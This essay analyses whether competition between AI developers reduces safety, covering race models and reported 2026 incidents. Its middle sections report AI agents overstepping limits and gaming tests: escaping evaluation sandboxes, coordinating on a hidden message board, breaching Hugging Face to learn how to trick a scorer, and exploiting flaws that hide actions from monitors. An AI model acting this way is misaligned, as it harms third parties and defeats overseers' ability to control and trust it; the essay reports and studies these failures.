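In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, if μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and four teams each choose 0.25. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 75% with four.

Neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone. When both choose a safety level of 0.5, each has a payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team that cuts its safety to 0.4 wins 59.5% of the time, but its payoff falls to 0.238. Raising safety to 0.6 instead reduces its chance of winning to 40.5% and its payoff to 0.243. Yet if both teams chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and get 0.5, twice its payoff in the race.

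A larger μ makes the race safer, because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team can gain by being careless.

### If everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose instead that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If Δ is 0.2, the second team must be 0.2 less safe than the leader to draw level.

If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and its payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it concedes, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent when these are equal:

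*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* (capped at 1) without tempting the follower to undercut it. This result also agrees with the paper. A known lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 at *e* = 1 and 0.5 at *e* = 0.4. At *e* = 0.4, the follower gets 0.3 whether it concedes or undercuts.

In this equilibrium, the follower never builds anything and so never wins, but the leader still has to give up safety because the follower could otherwise overtake it. The leader can choose more safety if its lead is larger, and less if its rival's enmity is greater. Halving that enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead does.

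Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. This matters for Anthropic's plan to hold China back with export controls. Suppose such measures lengthen an American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also make China more afraid of losing, so that its enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.5 to 0.375, although the leader is further ahead. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured enmity between real developers.)

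Recursive self-improvement could also have opposing effects on safety. It would turn a lead of a few months into a larger gap in capability, which raises Δ, but it would also make coming second worse, which raises *e*.

### Is it safer to know how strong a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues also study a case in between, where each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then choose more safety than weak ones. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

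| What the teams know | μ = 1, *e* = 1 | μ = 2, *e* = 1 | μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the case. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team rarely wins when capability matters a lot. When everyone's capability is known, even two very strong teams reduce safety if they are closely matched. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that developers might do better to keep their knowledge secret where capability matters a lot or enmity is high, though they noted that secrecy makes agreements harder.

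Their result relies on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, include luck. In their model of two states, *decisiveness* measures how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the earlier formula, Δ/*e*, and the follower's approaches (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. When decisiveness is lower, a state gains less by reducing safety, so both states choose more of it.

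Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, it is more dangerous only when decisiveness, the degree to which performance rather than luck determines the winner, is above about 6. At that value, a state whose performance is 0.1 better wins about 65% of the time. Below it, public knowledge is safer because a state that sees it is far behind gives up instead of gambling.

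Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States raced to catch up, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only four. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also count Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, as a case where public proof of capability started a race. They explain the difference by saying that the Americans were close behind in space but believed they were far behind in missiles. Both cases involve the same two rivals and closely related rockets, so the explanation looks fitted afterwards, and the cases do little to test the model.

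A more serious challenge to secrecy comes from models in which developers can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. If either firm exceeds that level, both are at risk. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that slows down wants to know soon if its rival does not. This model fits AI companies better than a single sprint does, since they watch one another's releases for years and often keep their best models to themselves for months. Secrecy could still be safer in a final sprint between bitter enemies, but it would undermine any earlier attempt to slow down together.

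### Followers who gamble

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that when competitors know their relative positions, a close race is the most dangerous kind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a close race is not always the most dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. At each stage, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that is behind can still win by luck.

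If enmity is low, or the follower's technology is too poor to give it much chance of winning, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. A hostile follower with fairly good technology takes risks with safety because that is its best remaining chance of winning. If this follower catches up, it becomes more cautious because it can achieve the same performance more safely. The leader may also take more risks when it faces a hostile follower like this, to win before the follower causes a disaster.

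A laboratory experiment gives this some support. In the game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two players act as companies and choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development always earns more in that round but raises the player's own risk of losing out later. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of stopping after each one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But the players had small stakes and no staff, customers or regulators to answer to, so the experiment is better evidence about people's instincts than about what a company would do.

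Developers who are behind in a race can also cause disasters. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause one, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between states in which the loser's tests can cause disasters too. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, a careful leader can do less to protect everyone, and both states choose less safety when enmity between them is high.

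### How safer technology can increase the danger

Better safety research often makes a race less dangerous, but it can also lead developers to use technology they had avoided. Economists call this *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks when each risk seems smaller.

Stafford and colleagues give an example with low enmity (*e* = 0.3). When deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, the states can hold back. Both wait while one is ahead, and if the follower catches up, both deploy the weaker, safer version. Once the risk falls below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

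With the authors' settings, one can work out the chance that the race ends in disaster when one state starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has a 25% risk, the total is about 4%, because the states leave that version alone. Safety research that cuts the risk to 15% raises the total to about 16%. A further cut to 6% still leaves a total of about 6%. (These totals assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.)

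Safety research can backfire in this way only if the racers are already holding back, and the improvement is large enough to tempt them to take more risk but too small to remove most of the danger. If enmity is so high that they are using their most dangerous technology anyway, making it safer reduces the risk, so the result is not an argument against safety research in a reckless race. It applies more to a developer that is holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos until it had stronger safeguards. If a developer releases a model because of such safeguards, and they fail more often than it expects, the public may be worse off than if the safeguards had never existed.

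### More companies, and more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. In the model, if the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms increases the share spent on speed and raises existential risk.

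When more than a certain number of firms compete, they race to build AGI even though each firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still build it. It could also explain why companies ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

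According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model also suggests that rivals should slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to caution. Amodei's race to the top needs this kind of response, but in the model rivals slow down because they have less to fear, not because customers or recruits admire the careful firm.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that competing laboratories do too little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The paper models three laboratories during a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow a rule limiting the computing power each puts into capability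 research, the period takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. If only one follows the rule, its rivals slow down somewhat, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

These laboratories race because each wants the commercial prize for coming first and because each counts only its own share of the harm its speed may cause. The prize matters more in the main example, where removing it first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Its share falls to 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removing the two causes. If all laboratories published their findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and both causes would disappear. Real publication is slower and only partial, and it would also help foreign rivals.

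The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The benefit of delay depends on his assumption that safety knowledge grows by the same amount every month, however slowly capability advances. Devoting more computing power to safety helps less, partly because he assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. Even if every laboratory devotes five times as much of its computing power to safety, the risk of a race falls only from 75% to 53.6%. His comparison between one laboratory's restraint and a common rule is more useful than these percentages.

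*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But competition can also make a firm wait, so that it can learn from what happens to its rivals' products. Waiting for this reason is more plausible for product releases than for research, because a company can see how customers respond to a rival's product but can't see the rival's research.

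### What could reverse the result

*Racing to the Precipice* models a one-time race without rules between teams that can gain speed only by giving up safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change developers' incentives.

Repeated play can reverse the result without any outside authority. Fudenberg and Koh focus on equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. They find that pacing is the only such equilibrium when the danger is high, safety advances quickly and firms already earn a lot. When all three are low, the firms always race. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Developers now have large revenues to lose, but this favours pacing only if they also believe the danger is serious.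 RAND, an American research organisation, modelled states deciding whether to accelerate AGI. Its results are less hopeful, suggesting that states' incentives will continue to favour acceleration, though RAND concedes that the model does not capture the full complexity of the race.

Rivals might also bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that a follower may agree not to pursue a dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it. The agreement needs no outside enforcer because both sides do better by keeping it. But each must be able to verify that the other is complying, and when the prize is large, the agreement works only for certain gaps between leader and follower.

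Regulation could raise the leader's safety level in the example with a known lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, where the leader chose only 0.2. If the law required at least 0.5 from everyone, the leader could choose 0.7 and still come first, because the follower would have to go below the legal minimum to win. This only works if the follower also obeys the law, and an American rule could bind OpenAI but not a laboratory in China.

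Liability can have the same effect. Suppose a developer whose AI does serious harm must pay damages equal to the value of winning. A follower that undercuts a leader at 0.7 then has about an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 1, which is worth no more than conceding, so the leader can again choose 0.7. Liability cannot deter a total disaster, because no one would be left to pay or collect damages. It might deter the smaller accidents that the model leaves out. Those accidents could also frighten developers and governments into being more careful before anything worse happens.

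Smaller accidents do not remove the incentive to race. Stafford and colleagues tried a version of their model in which a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it. Their main results still held, because losing the race still harmed the loser.

The assumption that safety always slows a developer down may be the most important one for AI companies. Business customers want models that follow instructions, and if they pay enough for reliability, some safety work helps a company win, so competition could increase safety. But customers reward only the safety they can see in a product. They cannot easily tell whether a developer tested a model for long enough before using it in its own research, so developers still face pressure to shorten that testing.

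## Has the race weakened developers' own safety and security?

Developers lost control of their models several times in 2026, mostly during internal training and testing. The companies have described many of these failures in detail, but it is harder to tell whether the race caused them. Even without rivals, a developer can be careless, or can take care and still misjudge a new kind of model. The best evidence that the race was to blame would be a case where a developer knew of a safer option and rejected it to save time or protect its position.

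### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It gave *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, a set of 898 security problems called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

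The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports. Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

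The incident also showed that safeguards against misuse can hinder defenders. Commercial models' safeguards could not distinguish Hugging Face's investigators from attackers, so the company analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the tests, but they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried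 about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI attributes this behaviour partly to training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. They also rarely gave up. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board.

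### Why nobody stopped the agents

OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests within days, while the people leading the response still did not know about the message board. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face until about a week after it happened.

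OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When it ran the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

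OpenAI says it used fewer safeguards because it wanted to find out what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that stop a model from attempting an attack, but not to leave the model unmonitored. The lack of monitoring is consistent with the economists' point that customers reward only the safety they can see, but it could also have been a simple oversight. OpenAI had already built the monitors, so using them on these tests would have taken computing power but probably little time.

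The decision to carry on after the June alert gives more reason to suspect competitive pressure, because stopping would have delayed the work. But OpenAI does not name competition as a cause, and nothing published about the decision shows that the staff on call were thinking about a deadline or a rival.

No independent investigator has yet reported on this question. Greenblatt explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, excluding the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be allowed to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The interviews could show whether anyone felt too rushed to stop the tests.

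### Similar failures at other developers

Anthropic announced similar breaches about a week after OpenAI did, PBS reported. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's first three cases dated back to April. Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) describes two more incidents that became public in September, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a later one at OpenAI.

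| Developer and date | What happened | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system during a security test | Unauthorised access |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Claude models breached three organisations during wrongly configured security tests | A malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Agents attacked RubyGems, a public software repository | Agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to obtain users' login details |
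| Meta, disclosed by late August 2026 | Models hacked real systems during tests before release | Unauthorised access |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A research model took advantage of a configuration error | Limited access to the internet, which OpenAI says it contained |

When these reports give a cause, it is technical, such as a badly configured test. None of them shows that a company took a shortcut to beat a rival.

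Google is missing from the table. It may have contained its models better, or it may have searched less thoroughly for failures. Anthropic expanded its review to about 481 million transcripts after finding its fourth case, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that searches more thoroughly will have more to disclose, so the number of known incidents is a poor measure of how careful each company is.

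Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. When several companies fail in similar ways within a few months, one company's culture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Competition could be a shared cause, but so could the companies' similar training methods and tests.

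Competition may also affect the kind of models developers build. Business customers want agents that can work for a long time without giving up, and developers compete to provide them. OpenAI describes a new model that often looked for ways to get around the limits of its test environment, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. The persistence that makes such a model useful also makes it more likely to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI now rewards models in training for stopping safely when a task is impossible. If this works, customers should get agents that are both better and safer, so competition does not have to work against safety here.

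### What employees say about the race

Some people who have worked at these companies blame competition. Jacob Coxon researched AI training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in early September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thinks OpenAI's staff have not fully taken in what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible.

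Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as publicity for the company. Fortune (2026) counts his departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the frontier companies since 2023. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI in May 2024, saying safety had taken a back seat to products.

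Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic backed some of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

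Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, makes the most direct accusation. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He proposes more outside scrutiny, and was about to join METR.

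These people have seen how the companies work, and they broadly agree about the pressure. But in public they have made only general judgements and haven't identified a test a company skipped or a safety project it cancelled to keep up. Judging that companies "underinvest" also depends on how much safety work a person thinks is enough. Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked on safety, and a safety researcher might say a company underinvested even if it had no competitors.

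### Shorter testing and poor grades

The evidence about testing time is more specific. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous capabilities. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

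The accounts of shorter testing come closer than the security incidents to showing that competition weakened a particular precaution. Their main weakness is that they came from unnamed people. Companies also release models more often now, and a small update may need less testing than GPT-4 did. Testing time hasn't shrunk steadily either, since Anthropic held back Mythos for four months in 2026 and OpenAI later dropped a model it had planned to release.

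In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its preparations to control AI that surpasses people.

The three leaders had the best grades, which suggests that racing hard isn't enough to make a company careless. The grades fit better with models in which trailing companies take more risks. However, a rich company can also afford more safety staff and more published policies, and good policies don't guarantee good practice. Anthropic and OpenAI, which shared the top grade, later disclosed most of the known incidents of 2026.

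### Hiding designs from rivals and from overseers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they had warned colleagues about new model designs that could speed up progress but make models harder to understand or control.

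The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI began its investigation after a September article about GPT-6 Astra. The model reportedly uses a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reported concerns that the model was harder to monitor for misbehaviour.

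Such a design could weaken the safeguard that, according to OpenAI, would have caught the July attack early. It makes a model more capable, but the developer may no longer be able to follow what the model is planning. A developer that rejects the design may lose ground to a rival that adopts it. OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the fired researchers that keeping frontier models monitorable "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI". They seem to concede that a company may not keep this safeguard if its competitors give it up.

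This is good evidence that competition threatens a specific safeguard, but it does not show that OpenAI chose Astra's design to beat a competitor. The three researchers might have both broken the rules and been right about the danger.

The need to keep designs from rivals also limits outside oversight. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access to its offices, internal tools and systems, but told its own employees not to share some information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Companies have good reasons to protect their designs from theft, but outside evaluators need to know if a design makes a model harder to monitor.

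### Why faster progress makes models worth stealing

A developer's most valuable secret is its models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards.

Theft lets a follower close the gap with the leader at once. Faster progress increases what a thief can gain in one step, since a six-month lead was worth far more in the earlier example once capability doubled every two months. But it also makes the stolen copy go out of date sooner. At that rate, the leader's newest model would be twice as capable as the stolen one after two months. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or use the stolen model to speed up its own research, which takes a lot of chips. A state or a large company could do this much more easily than a criminal gang.

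Strong protection takes time because a developer's systems depend on thousands of programs, many written by others. In 2024, RAND researchers set out five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which would withstand the best efforts of the most capable states to steal them. The researchers judged that no developer could reach that level yet, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

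Developers are still finding basic weaknesses. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has repaired more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, and is gradually replacing outside software with its own. Anthropic was still doing this work during its November delay. OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI could not have avoided this flaw just by hiring more people to check its own code.

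In October METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The two organizations were looking for ways agents could escape oversight, but a thief could use some of the same openings to steal weights. In July, OpenAI's agents had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. A company that cannot keep its own agents out of such systems would probably struggle to keep out a capable foreign intelligence service.

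Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The figures are Anthropic's own and support its case for stricter export controls.

Competition clearly motivates this kind of copying, but that doesn't mean the race made Anthropic careless. Distillers can reach Claude because Anthropic sells access to so many customers. Selling to fewer people would make copying harder, but it would also reduce the revenue that keeps Anthropic near the front. A distilled model may pick up Claude's abilities without all its safeguards, so the commercial success of a careful developer can help less careful competitors.

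### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has slowed down more than once since July. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for some kinds of work. It then paused *reinforcement learning*, which trains models by rewarding good results, for two weeks in August on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training and evaluations continued. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

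The delays were short. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the attack, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training all its most capable models for 11 days. Teams of agents tried to break out of the company's test environments and found ways to reach the live internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

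OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Anthropic stopped some security tests and paused its higher-risk training for several weeks in August.

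These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition always overrides safety. OpenAI held back a flagship release for nearly two months because of how the model behaved, while it was trying to win business customers from Anthropic and raise money from investors.

OpenAI does not seem to have fallen behind after pausing training twice. The pauses totaled 25 days, less than the few months that often separate the leading American companies. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a day before Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and Parekh's comparison in November gave OpenAI and Anthropic equal model scores. OpenAI says its new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

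Benton's claim that a developer loses too much by falling behind therefore looks exaggerated for a pause of a few weeks. But Anthropic was slowing some of its work at the same time, so this was not a clean test of one developer slowing down alone. OpenAI was also under unusual outside pressure. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

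A longer pause may prove necessary. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report on Axios's interviews with more than two dozen people, says some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are more capable but harder to control. People at the companies are discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company has announced that it will do either across its next generation of models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because OpenAI had never meant to release the model that led the attack.

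## Does a bid for dominance turn other powers against the leader?

Foreign states may respond to a developer's lead by trying to catch up with it or stop it, and its own government may decide that no private company should hold so much power. Most of the theory is about foreign states, but the best evidence so far concerns the leader's own government, because Washington used its powers against Anthropic twice in 2026.

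### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a publicly funded race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions motivating such a race also imply that it would be self-defeating.

As Katzke and Futerman reconstruct it, the case for racing rests on two assumptions. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. Its power would have to grow suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a slow rise, and it would have to overcome their nuclear weapons. The second is that states understand this and act rationally, putting their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman identify three dangers that would follow if both assumptions were true, without claiming that either is.

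The first danger is war. A nuclear power is hard to conquer because it can retaliate. If superintelligence could prevent that retaliation, China and Russia would lose their main protection as soon as an American project succeeded. So they would have a reason to attack before the project was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

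Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a US superintelligence project might avoid a Chinese attack and find none of them promising. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The project might stay secret, but its buildings, power use and supply chain would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a very close race, which would leave no time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China keeps up if its spies can steal the research and has more reason to attack if they can't.

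If the project survives, its builders must control an AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing to a foreign enemy. Losing control would also be more likely than in slower AI development. Only very fast progress could put one state out of its rivals' reach, and fast progress leaves little time to replace control methods that worked on weaker models.

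Even if the builders keep control of the AI, the few people who direct it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so the United States could lose the democracy it was racing to protect even if it won the race. Racing adds to this danger because the project has to be quick and secret, which prevents the public from overseeing it.

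The weakest step in the argument about war is the one from having a reason to attack to actually attacking. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025), but never did. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict, but the players risked no real losses. Still, China has some grounds for fear. Amodei's entente strategy openly seeks military superiority for democracies, and he called the result he hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

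### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

People who think the race is inevitable often treat it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the three dangers turn it into a *trust dilemma*, in which racing is the better choice only if the other side races too. State A would rank the possible outcomes like this:

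| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B holds back | Best | Second |
| Both hold back | Second | Best |
| Both race | Third | Third |
| A holds back, B races | Worst | Worst |

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ only in the order of A's top two outcomes, but that order affects what an agreement can achieve. If A were certain that B would keep an agreement, A would still break it in a prisoner's dilemma but would have no reason to in a trust dilemma.

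In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of the trust dilemma, state A scores 10 if both states hold back, 2 if only A races, 1 if both race and 0 if only B races. If B holds back with probability *p*, A can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one ninth. In the earlier example of a security dilemma, where mutual restraint scored 3 instead of 10, the threshold was one half. States that stand to lose more from a race need less trust to avoid it, so an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed a violation. However, the score of 10 is invented, and a government that thinks the dangers are exaggerated would put it much lower.

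### Would a state still rather win alone?

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state that cares only about survival decides to race. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It races because the 10% risk of ruin from racing is lower than the 20% risk from holding back.

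The result depends on distrust of China. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back. The example also leaves out war. If racing brought a 15% chance of a ruinous war before the project was finished, the chance of coming through safely would be 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5%, and racing would be the worse choice even without an agreement.

A harder objection is that some states want more than survival. Let mutual restraint be worth 1 to a state, ruin be worth 0, and winning alone be worth *V*. If the state has an 80% chance of getting past each of the three dangers, it has a 51% chance of getting past them all. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 0.51*V*, which is attractive only if winning is worth about twice as much as mutual restraint. If the chance of getting past each danger is 95%, the chance of getting past all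 three rises to 86%, and winning need only be worth about 17% more than mutual restraint.

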